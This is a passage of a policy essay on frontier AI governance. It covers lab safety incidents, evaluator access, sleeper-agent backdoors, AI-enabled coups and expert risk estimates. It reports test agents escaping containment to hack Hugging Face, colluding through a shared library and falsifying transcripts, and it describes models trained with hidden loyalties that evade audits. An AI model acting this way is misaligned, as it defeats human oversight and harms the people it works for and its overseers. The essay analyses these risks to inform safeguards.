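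At both Anthropic and OpenAI, staff were testing how well a model could attack computers, and the model reached real ones. Anthropic's accidents happened in tests that people had set up wrongly, so a good checklist might have prevented them. OpenAI's agents had to break through barriers, so OpenAI needed stronger containment or better-behaved models.

The delays before disclosure differed widely. Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest break-in more than three months after it happened, though Anthropic may not have known about it for most of that time. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack ten days after the attack began, but Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in and announced it. If the victim had been a small company without a security team, the public might have learned of the attack much later.

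Outside testers are another possible source of accidents. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI and the security company Irregular as separate from the July attack. Irregular has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A contractor that sets up a test badly could repeat the mistake at several laboratories, but if it learns from an accident, it can correct its tests for all of them.

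Laboratories share tools as well as contractors. ExploitGym's impossible tasks came from its outside developers, and the service that failed at OpenAI ran on software from another company, JFrog. Any laboratory that used the same test with the same software would have had both problems, even if it was otherwise independent.

### Whether such accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He considered accidents "normal" in systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before people can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because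 each device makes the system more complex.

In its complex research environment, OpenAI had provided a shared software library so that agents would not need the public internet, and the agents used it to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. An engineer who checked each test separately could easily have missed both dangers.

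The evidence for tight coupling is mixed. Once the agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's servers, they gained administrator access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Few security teams could investigate and respond in that time. But OpenAI had about nine weeks between the first attempt to reach the internet and the attack. Its staff investigated twice, and someone could have stopped the tests on 27 June.

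This supports Perrow's critics, who study what they call high-reliability organizations. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power systems that had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory implies. They credited constant training, backup systems and a willingness to let the people closest to a danger act on it. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can halt a landing. OpenAI's on-call staff could also have stopped the test in June, but chose to let it continue.

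The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The military had many of the features that the Berkeley group recommended, but Sagan still found a long series of near misses. He also found that people often hid or played down failures to protect their organization, which made the failures harder to learn from. AI companies have the same temptation, and their competitors and investors may also read anything they admit.

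High-reliability organizations also have years to get used to their equipment. An aircraft carrier crew works with planes that behave much the same from year to year, whereas a laboratory gets a new model every few months, and each may find a way out that the last one missed. The Hugging Face attack was probably preventable. But Perrow's argument will get stronger if companies run larger groups of more capable agents, because there will be more interactions to foresee and less time to react.

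### Fewer laboratories or safer ones

If n laboratories each have a yearly chance p of a serious accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that p is 2%. This is an invented figure, but it allows a comparison between closing laboratories and making them safer:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one serious accident |
|---|---|
| Five laboratories, 2% each | 9.6% |
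| Two laboratories, 2% each | 4.0% |
| Five laboratories, 1% each | 4.9% |
| Five laboratories, 2% each, half of it from a shared fault | 5.9% |
| Two laboratories that take over the work of all five | 9.6% |

Halving the risk of an accident at every laboratory reduces the total risk nearly as much as closing three of them. It is also much easier to reverse if it is a mistake, and it does not leave two companies in control of the whole industry.

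This calculation changes if the laboratories share methods. Suppose a fault in a common tool has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident at every laboratory, and each laboratory's total risk is still 2%. The chance of at least one accident falls to 5.9%, because some of the accidents happen together. But the chance that all five laboratories have an accident in the same year rises from about one in 300 million to 1%. Closing three laboratories reduces the 5.9% to 3.0% but leaves the shared fault in place. Correcting the fault reduces the 5.9% only to 4.9%, but nearly eliminates the chance that all five have an accident together.

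The size of each laboratory also matters. If two laboratories take over the work of five, each runs two and a half times as many agents and tests. If the same amount of work carries the same risk as before, each laboratory's yearly risk of an accident rises to about 4.9%, and the chance of at least one accident is still 9.6%. Reducing the number of companies then gains the government nothing. It could even make things worse, because larger groups of agents may do more damage. If the damage per accident also grew two and a half times, so would the expected total damage.

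A merger would still help if the remaining companies were more careful than those they replaced, or if less competition gave them time to take more care. The benefit would come from the extra care, which a government can also require without a merger.

### Acting before a model's release

Amodei wants risk assessments before training and internal use, so they would cover even a research model that never goes on sale. Assessors of ExploitGym could have asked whether every task had a solution, whether agents could contact each other and what would happen if a barrier failed. ExploitGym's creators had already said publicly that some tasks might be impossible. Assessors would probably have missed the unknown software flaws, but they could have insisted on barriers that did not all depend on one service.

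OpenAI has since announced this kind of containment. Its August plan requires high-risk model code to run inside isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network control. The company also plans to use its own models to look for weaknesses and to centralize incident response. These are sensible fixes, but the law does not require other laboratories to make them.

Incident reporting could spread the lessons, but SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could argue that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, and the case for counting the warnings in May and June is even weaker. A rule that covered any unauthorised internet access by a model under test would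 have applied by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. American pilots have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since the 1970s, which is a useful precedent.

The company's reports need an outside check. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, whether training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months but suggests that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner.

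METR's investigation of the July attack was much more limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier training incidents, the company's response and its planned repairs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the starting date as 26 June but says that nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Both starting dates fall after May, so the investigators could not find out why the warnings that month had failed to stop the tests.

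OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR reports that this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it says so. METR admits that it made some decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have access like that of American air-accident investigators, required by law if necessary. This seems right for serious incidents, because investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to soften their criticism.

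Somebody must also have the authority to stop a run. If pausing a test costs $1 million and an accident would cost $100 million, a company should pause whenever the test has more than a 1% chance of causing an accident. The on-call staff on 27 June knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving around the research network, which was surely enough to justify a pause. A rule could require staff to stop a test by default after such an alert and get a senior employee's sign-off before resuming it. This rule would be harder to apply to a large training run, where a false alarm costs far more.

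### What evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators could check whether a company follows rules like these. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

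Anthropic is most cautious about sharing information on architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share even this information if the need is great enough and the release is approved internally. Anthropic also encourages its staff to speak to the six evaluators as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. In return, METR must keep the team's work separate from its other projects.

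METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could say, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

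METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government agency with the right to see everything could provide a second opinion without publishing any of it.

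Trust in evaluators also depends on who pays them. Anthropic is funding evaluations by the consulting company Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking for evaluators that have no other significant business with AI companies. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its July investigation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic thinks the money for evaluations should eventually come from a common pool or the government.

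Unlike a bank supervisor, which can use the state's legal powers, METR can publish a criticism but can't stop a training run. *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that developers remain responsible for safety and that the field has no established standards for access, reporting or funding. Altman has promised that OpenAI will give evaluators similar access, but neither his promise nor the White House accord is binding, so a company could withdraw access when it most needed scrutiny.

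More evaluators also mean more people who could leak secrets or become targets for thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. A law that requires access for evaluators should therefore set security standards for them too.

Even trustworthy evaluators need reliable records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two may have counted different things, but the disagreement is a good reason to keep a separate record that no agent under test can alter, and to give evaluators direct access to it.

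## Concentration of power in companies and governments

Licences, inspections and limits on training runs give whoever enforces them power over the companies that build frontier AI. They can also strengthen those companies, because a rule that slows the whole industry stops newcomers from catching up. If a government merges the companies into one project, outsiders may be unable to match what the project builds or notice how its leaders use it. Controlling a few laboratories and chip suppliers can make accidents and misuse less likely, but it can also make it easier for a small group to gain power that voters, courts and competitors cannot take back.

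### Market competition and political checks

People use "concentration" both for a loss of market competition, which leaves customers paying more or getting a worse product, and for a loss of political checks, which lets a company or an official use AI to override the law without anyone being able to stop them. Either can happen without the other. An electricity monopoly may overcharge its customers, but it can't take over the state, and five AI companies could compete fiercely for customers while all of them gave one president exclusive use of their best models.

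Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the five leading American developers give an index of about 2,200, though shares of compute are only a rough substitute for shares of sales. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the index to about 3,300. It would be more dangerous for one official to secretly gain control of all five companies, but the index would stay at 2,200. Antitrust law is therefore little help against secret control.

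### How a small group could seize power

Seizing a country today takes thousands of helpers. Soldiers must follow orders, civil servants must carry out decrees, and enough people must keep working. Any of them can refuse, as Soviet commanders did in August 1991 when coup leaders wanted them to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy.

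AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a head of government needs. A leader could introduce military robots and automated offices for ordinary reasons, since they cost less and spare soldiers' lives. The danger depends on whom these systems obey when an order is illegal. If they obey whoever is at the top, that person can carry out illegal orders without anyone else's consent.

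A plotter without a government post could instead use an AI model with a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave normally in every test but to serve him when it mattered. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, such a model could build the same loyalty into them. If the army then bought its software from that company, the plotter would control the army's machines.

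Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that part of this is already possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Anthropic later found that simple probes of such a model's internal activity could detect when it was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted these faults themselves, and a loyalty designed to escape audits might be much harder to find.

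The last danger Davidson and colleagues describe is exclusive access. For some months before a release, a few executives or officials may be the only people who can use a model that surpasses human experts at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They could run many copies of it while their opponents had nothing comparable. A lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when AI is improving faster.

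Armies and ministries still depend on people, so replacing them wholesale with AI is probably years away. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since OpenAI restricts who can use GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions. The restrictions are a sensible precaution against criminals, but they also give a few organizations, including the US government, a capability that nobody else can use or examine.

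A coup of this kind would also increase the danger from misaligned AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could hardly use many people to control those systems. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

Auditors can check for hidden loyalties in AI systems more easily when there are only a few developers to examine. But someone plotting a coup would also have fewer companies to corrupt, and if that person is the official in charge of the audits, giving the regulator more authority makes the coup easier.

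### One Western project or several

A government could concentrate control the most by merging all Western AGI work into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and power.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would end the race between them. Combining their chips could also extend the American lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down later. The government could protect a single project with its best security, and fewer projects would mean fewer chances for somebody to build a dangerously misaligned system.

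Each of these benefits might be small. Regulation could reduce racing between separate companies, and teams inside a merged project might still compete. Competing companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research to look responsible, and a merger would remove those reasons. China might respond by merging its own developers, or even by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could slow the American project. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, however large the project's lead.

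The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract stronger attacks sooner. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it could have more employees and buildings to protect. The American government could also help separate companies secure their models, or require them to do so.

The arguments about power weigh much more clearly against merging AI projects into one. A merger removes rivals who have both the expertise to recognise abuse and a reason to expose it. A single project also has no commercial need to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would probably have only weaker ones. A president has limited time and attention, so one project would have closer ties to the government than each of several would, which leaves fewer independent centres of power.

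Forethought concludes that merging the companies is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on an estimate that the chance of misalignment causing a catastrophe is below 10%, which is lower than many others think. Somebody who thought misalignment was much more likely, and expected a merger to reduce it substantially, could reasonably disagree.

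If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue equally and both make a profit. So although training costs push companies to merge, they don't make a single project inevitable, which is why some people favour planning for one. Governments also have a reason to wait, because they can merge separate companies later if they have to, whereas a single project with unrivalled AI might be able to resist being broken up.

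### Who gains from a slowdown

Even without a merger, a slowdown might entrench the companies that are already ahead. Regulatory capture occurs when firms turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

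Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his reply that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. Sacks accused them of wanting a cartel, with evaluators to police competitors that aren't at the frontier. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes Sacks as an AI investor, so he has interests of his own.

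Sacks is right that a frightened company can stop by itself, and Anthropic later postponed a training run. But in Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The antitrust problem is also real. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down.

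Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would lock them out. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few laboratories that already have the most compute, money and customers. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which releases open-source AI tools and is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the leaders. He expects that whoever is ahead when a freeze begins will dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller companies in this position may have to sell to a larger rival or close.

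Whether this fear is justified depends on who has to slow down. If every company stops development for a year, Bellamy's institute will still be six months behind, and the leaders will have had a year to sign up more customers. If only the leaders stop, the institute could catch up in about six months. A limit on the most capable models would therefore help smaller developers catch up technically, though the leaders would keep their chips and customers.

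Amodei says Anthropic tries to design rules in this second way. He replied that many of the rules the company has supported exempt firms with little revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Such exemptions matter because compliance has fixed costs. A $5 million audit takes 0.01% of yearly revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% at one that earns $50 million.

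An exemption can also stop working as the technology changes. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a threshold covering only frontier models today will eventually cover ordinary ones, including those of small firms that can't afford to comply. He would regulate companies rather than individual models. California's SB 53 partly does this by reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

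Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) compares an AI regulator with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. The comparison is a fair warning about licences, because the board decided who could enter the market, but it is less relevant to a safety test that applies only to the largest developers. Kahn prefers the example of restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 even though they must obey many rules. But opening a restaurant costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so AI regulation could harm competition far more than his example suggests.

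Open-weight models are the most difficult case because they spread power but also make misuse harder to prevent. Thousands of people can run one without asking its developer. In Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), Sacks warns that voluntary standards could become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. Amodei told his critics that he wants rules that allow open-weight models but address their particular risks. He added that these models only partly solve the concentration of power, because people still need compute to run them.

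Amodei's point about compute is also a reason that open models offer limited protection against a coup. A public model four months behind the leader's is a useful check while progress is slow, because it gives defenders nearly the same abilities as the leader. If AI were improving itself quickly, a four-month gap could be decisive, and the leader would also have many more chips.

### Officials with authority over a general-purpose technology

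Regulators can also concentrate power, and in 2026 the American government exercised considerable power over AI companies without a licensing law. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages. Mythos 5 returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had made significant progress.

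The officials may have had good security reasons, and Axios' account does not show that they abused their power. But a company that needs a minister's letter to sell its product has a strong reason not to criticise the minister. Several investors and executives told Axios that they wanted clear rules rather than case-by-case decisions. Kahn reports that Britain began to assess what losing access to frontier models would cost its economy, partly because the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5.

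Companies influence officials as well. In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (May 2026) described one successful attempt. Chalfant (2026) wrote in *Debatable* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun spending on politics to influence AI rules. A close relationship between a few companies and a few officials could weaken political checks even if the companies still competed for customers.

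Ball sees a further danger in a central AI regulator. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers and many other professionals, who would therefore have a reason to lobby the regulator. For example, lawyers might persuade it to require a licensed lawyer to check every legal answer an AI system gives. An agency that Congress created to prevent catastrophes could end up deciding which jobs AI may do. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

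Ball would instead let the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Competition among certifiers makes it harder for one interest group to capture the whole system, but it also gives developers a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Protecting developers from lawsuits also weakens a check that doesn't depend on any regulator.

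### Keeping rivals while reducing the race

Having fewer developers reduces the pressure to cut corners but also leaves fewer people who could expose an abuse. If each of n developers has a chance d of discovering and exposing a plot at any one of the others, the chance that at least one rival does so is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose that d is 30%. The table sets this beside the risks from the 2013 racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 4, e = 1 and every team's capability known:

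| Independent developers | Risk of disaster from racing | Chance that a rival exposes a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 23% | 30% |
| Three | 32% | 51% |
| Five | 45% | 76% |

Going from five developers to two halves the risk from racing but makes a plot much more likely to stay hidden. Halving the enmity between five teams would reduce the racing risk nearly as much and keep all four of a plotter's rivals as potential witnesses. The value of d is invented, and the rivals' chances of exposing a plot are not independent if the same official can silence every company. Still, the comparison favours keeping several developers and supervising them, provided that supervision reduces racing.

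Supervision could include a requirement that an outside body approve any significantly more capable model before a company trains it, which is one of the designs that Forethought suggests. This body would itself be a dangerous place to concentrate authority. Under multiparty control, several independent parties would have to agree, and the cryptographic lock on training runs that Sastry and colleagues describe could enforce their decision. Suppose that each party has a 10% chance of approving a run meant for a power grab and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one:

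| Who must approve | Chance of allowing an abusive run | Chance of blocking a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of five parties | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five parties | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule works much better than either extreme, but only if the parties are independent. Five officials whom the same president can dismiss are effectively one party. A better panel might include people chosen by the opposition, a court and an allied government. An international project could divide control between several countries, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. A lock on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist, so the same principle would have to apply to their most dangerous uses.

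Officials' power to block models also needs limits. Amodei's proposed law would subject this power to a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a blog post hostile to the plan. A good process would require written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal to a court, none of which a private request from the White House provides. These details may soon matter, because Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass AI legislation.

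Davidson and colleagues also want rules for how governments use AI. Military AI systems should refuse to help with a coup, and the army should buy them from several independent suppliers so that one supplier's model with a hidden loyalty could not control the whole force. These rules are easiest to adopt before the systems are in use, when nobody yet depends on them for power. Their weakness is that developers can't yet make models reliably refuse illegal orders.

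To prevent exclusive access, outsiders have to know what models a company has. Developers could report the abilities of their unreleased models and how much compute each internal project uses. An executive who ran thousands of copies for a secret purpose would then have to falsify the reports or explain the missing compute. Developers could also require a second person's approval before anyone uses a model without its normal safeguards. Embedded evaluators could check the reports and the approvals, but they would need to report to more than one authority in case the government was involved in the misuse.

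Wider access to the models themselves would also limit the leading project's power. Forethought suggests making that project sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods). Selling access is safer because the seller can still monitor customers. Selling weights would limit the leader's power more, but each additional copy makes theft more likely.

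Someone inside the laboratory also has to be willing to report wrongdoing. It is unclear whether SB 53 would protect an employee who warns about a model with a hidden loyalty that has not yet hurt anyone. A law could explicitly protect employees who report attempts to seize power or conceal a model's loyalties, and let them report to a legislature or court as well as to the executive. This protection will become less useful as AI takes over the work inside laboratories, because fewer employees will be there to notice anything.

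### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose their influence even if nobody plotted to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

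The process could begin with ordinary business decisions, such as a company replacing its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink, a larger share of tax revenue comes from companies that run AI, and the government listens to them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens and give them less say. Companies and officials may then also use AI to shape news and entertainment, which makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong. Every AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked, so solving alignment for each system would not be enough.

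Earlier waves of automation did not have this result, because people moved into new jobs that machines couldn't do. People who own shares or land would keep some economic power, and citizens would still have the vote. The danger is greatest if AI can also do the new jobs and too few people own enough to replace their lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that legal rights would protect people for long if the state no longer needed them. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since some groups with little economic power, such as pensioners, have kept much political influence.

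Controlling chip suppliers and frontier developers would do little to reduce this risk. Millions of employers decide whether to replace workers with AI, and many of them could use older or open-weight models, which limits on new training runs do not affect. Regulators also have no misconduct to forbid, because replacing an accountant with software is legal and usually makes the company more efficient. A cap on frontier models could delay the automation of the most difficult jobs, which would give governments time to spread ownership or strengthen democratic institutions, but governments would still have to take those steps.

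A few very large AI companies would at least be easy to tax, and a government could pay the proceeds to people who had lost their wages. But the state would depend on those companies for revenue, and the public would depend on the state for income. The payments would protect people's standard of living for as long as the government chose to continue them, but they would also give both the companies and the government more power over the recipients.

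## How much of the total risk this control reaches

A government that controls the frontier developers can do a lot about stolen models but very little about employers replacing staff with AI. Such control may also make it easier for someone to seize power. Whether it is worth having therefore depends on how much of the total risk comes from each of these.

The calculation is simple. If wᵢ is the share of all expected harm that arrives by route i, and fᵢ is the fraction of that harm that control removes, then control removes

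R = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ

of the total. The shares describe the world without the control and add up to 1. The fraction is negative where control adds risk. For example, if half the harm comes from misuse and half from power grabs, and control removes 40% of the first but adds 10% to the second, it removes 20% − 5% = 15% of the total.

R is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how dangerous AI is. Removing 15% of the risk lowers a 10% chance of catastrophe to 8.5%, and a 1% chance to 0.85%.

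### Counting each harm once

Racing has no share of its own in the sum, so a rule that slows the race appears as larger values of f. Suppose inspections alone would remove 15% of the harm from misalignment, and companies use the extra time from a slower race to remove another 10 percentage points. Then f for misalignment is 25%. Also giving racing a share, and crediting the rule with halving it, would count the same prevented accidents twice. Racing can also lower f, for example if export controls provoke a rival state into taking more risks.

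Counting overlapping routes separately causes a similar mistake. Grey and Segerie point out that misuse can enable misalignment when somebody corrupts a model's training. Suppose that, out of 100 units of expected harm, 60 involve misuse and 60 involve misalignment, because 20 involve both. Adding the two figures would suggest that a policy ending both removes 120 units. To avoid this, the 20 shared units should be counted once, either in their own category or under one of the other two. If a shared harm needs both causes, control is more likely to prevent it than a harm with one cause, because stopping either cause is enough. If control independently stops 40% of the misuse and 20% of the misalignment, it stops 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52% of the harms that need both.

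The fractions for different risks can also affect each other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, presumably because a model that faithfully pursues its user's aims will also pursue a criminal's. A law that pays for alignment research might therefore raise f for misalignment and lower it slightly for misuse.

The sum is least accurate when the total risk is very high. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of ending civilisation. The chance that at least one does so is 75%. Eliminating one danger still leaves a 50% risk from the other, so it removes only a third of the total, even though each danger seems to account for half.

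### What experts say about the shares

The survey question closest to this calculation dates from August 2020. Seventy-five researchers at AI safety and governance organizations, out of 135 invited, were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers, and to divide the probability among possible causes: three kinds of misaligned AI, a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named causes and 20% for "other". The median total for the three kinds of misaligned AI was 50%.

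Opinions varied widely around these medians. At least one respondent gave each cause 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two causes 10% or less. The survey did not list power concentration as a separate cause. It also came before ChatGPT and the current AI race, so it is mainly useful for showing how little even people in the same small field agreed.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated the severity of risks only in areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 people contributed to each estimate.

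For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once for a world that carries on as before, and again for one in which organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The last column below follows from the two before it:

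| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

The last column shouldn't be used directly as f in the formula, because the efforts the experts had in mind could include anything companies or governments might do, even measures that have nothing to do with frontier developers. Saeri and colleagues described these efforts only briefly, so different experts probably imagined different policies. They also didn't ask the experts which measures would work.

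The figures in the second column can't be used directly as shares either. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and those alone add up to more than 180%. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics" refers to racing, so it gets no share.

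Choosing one category to represent each route gives a rough split of the risk, but it leaves out 20 of the 24 categories. Scaled to add up to 100%, the shares are roughly 30% for misuse (weapons and cyberattacks), 25% for misalignment, 20% for diffuse harms (false information, 12.8% before scaling) and 25% for power centralization. The power centralization category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is a much broader problem than a coup. The estimates are also too uncertain to rank the risks. The 95% interval is 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

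The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. The study puts a $100 billion cyberattack and the extinction of humanity in the same top category, but a risk's share in the formula depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. A 21% chance of an event that kills a million people means 210,000 expected deaths. A 0.01% chance of an event that kills all eight billion means 800,000. Someone who measures harm in deaths could therefore accept every number in the table and still attribute most of the total risk to whichever risk they consider most likely to kill everyone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

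In the study, all the experts could also choose up to three risks that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

Experts disagree most about misalignment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the first International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts considered a loss of control over AI within the next several years implausible and others considered it likely. Even safety specialists are divided. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 of them and found that many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but that more of them opposed such standard views than the interviewer had expected. Asked in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) for the biggest misconception about catastrophic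 risk, one expert answered that unethical corporations are a more pressing problem than evil AI. Another thought that people overlook slow damage to society because they are thinking about rogue AI. These two answers would lead to very different estimates of how much of the total risk this control reaches.

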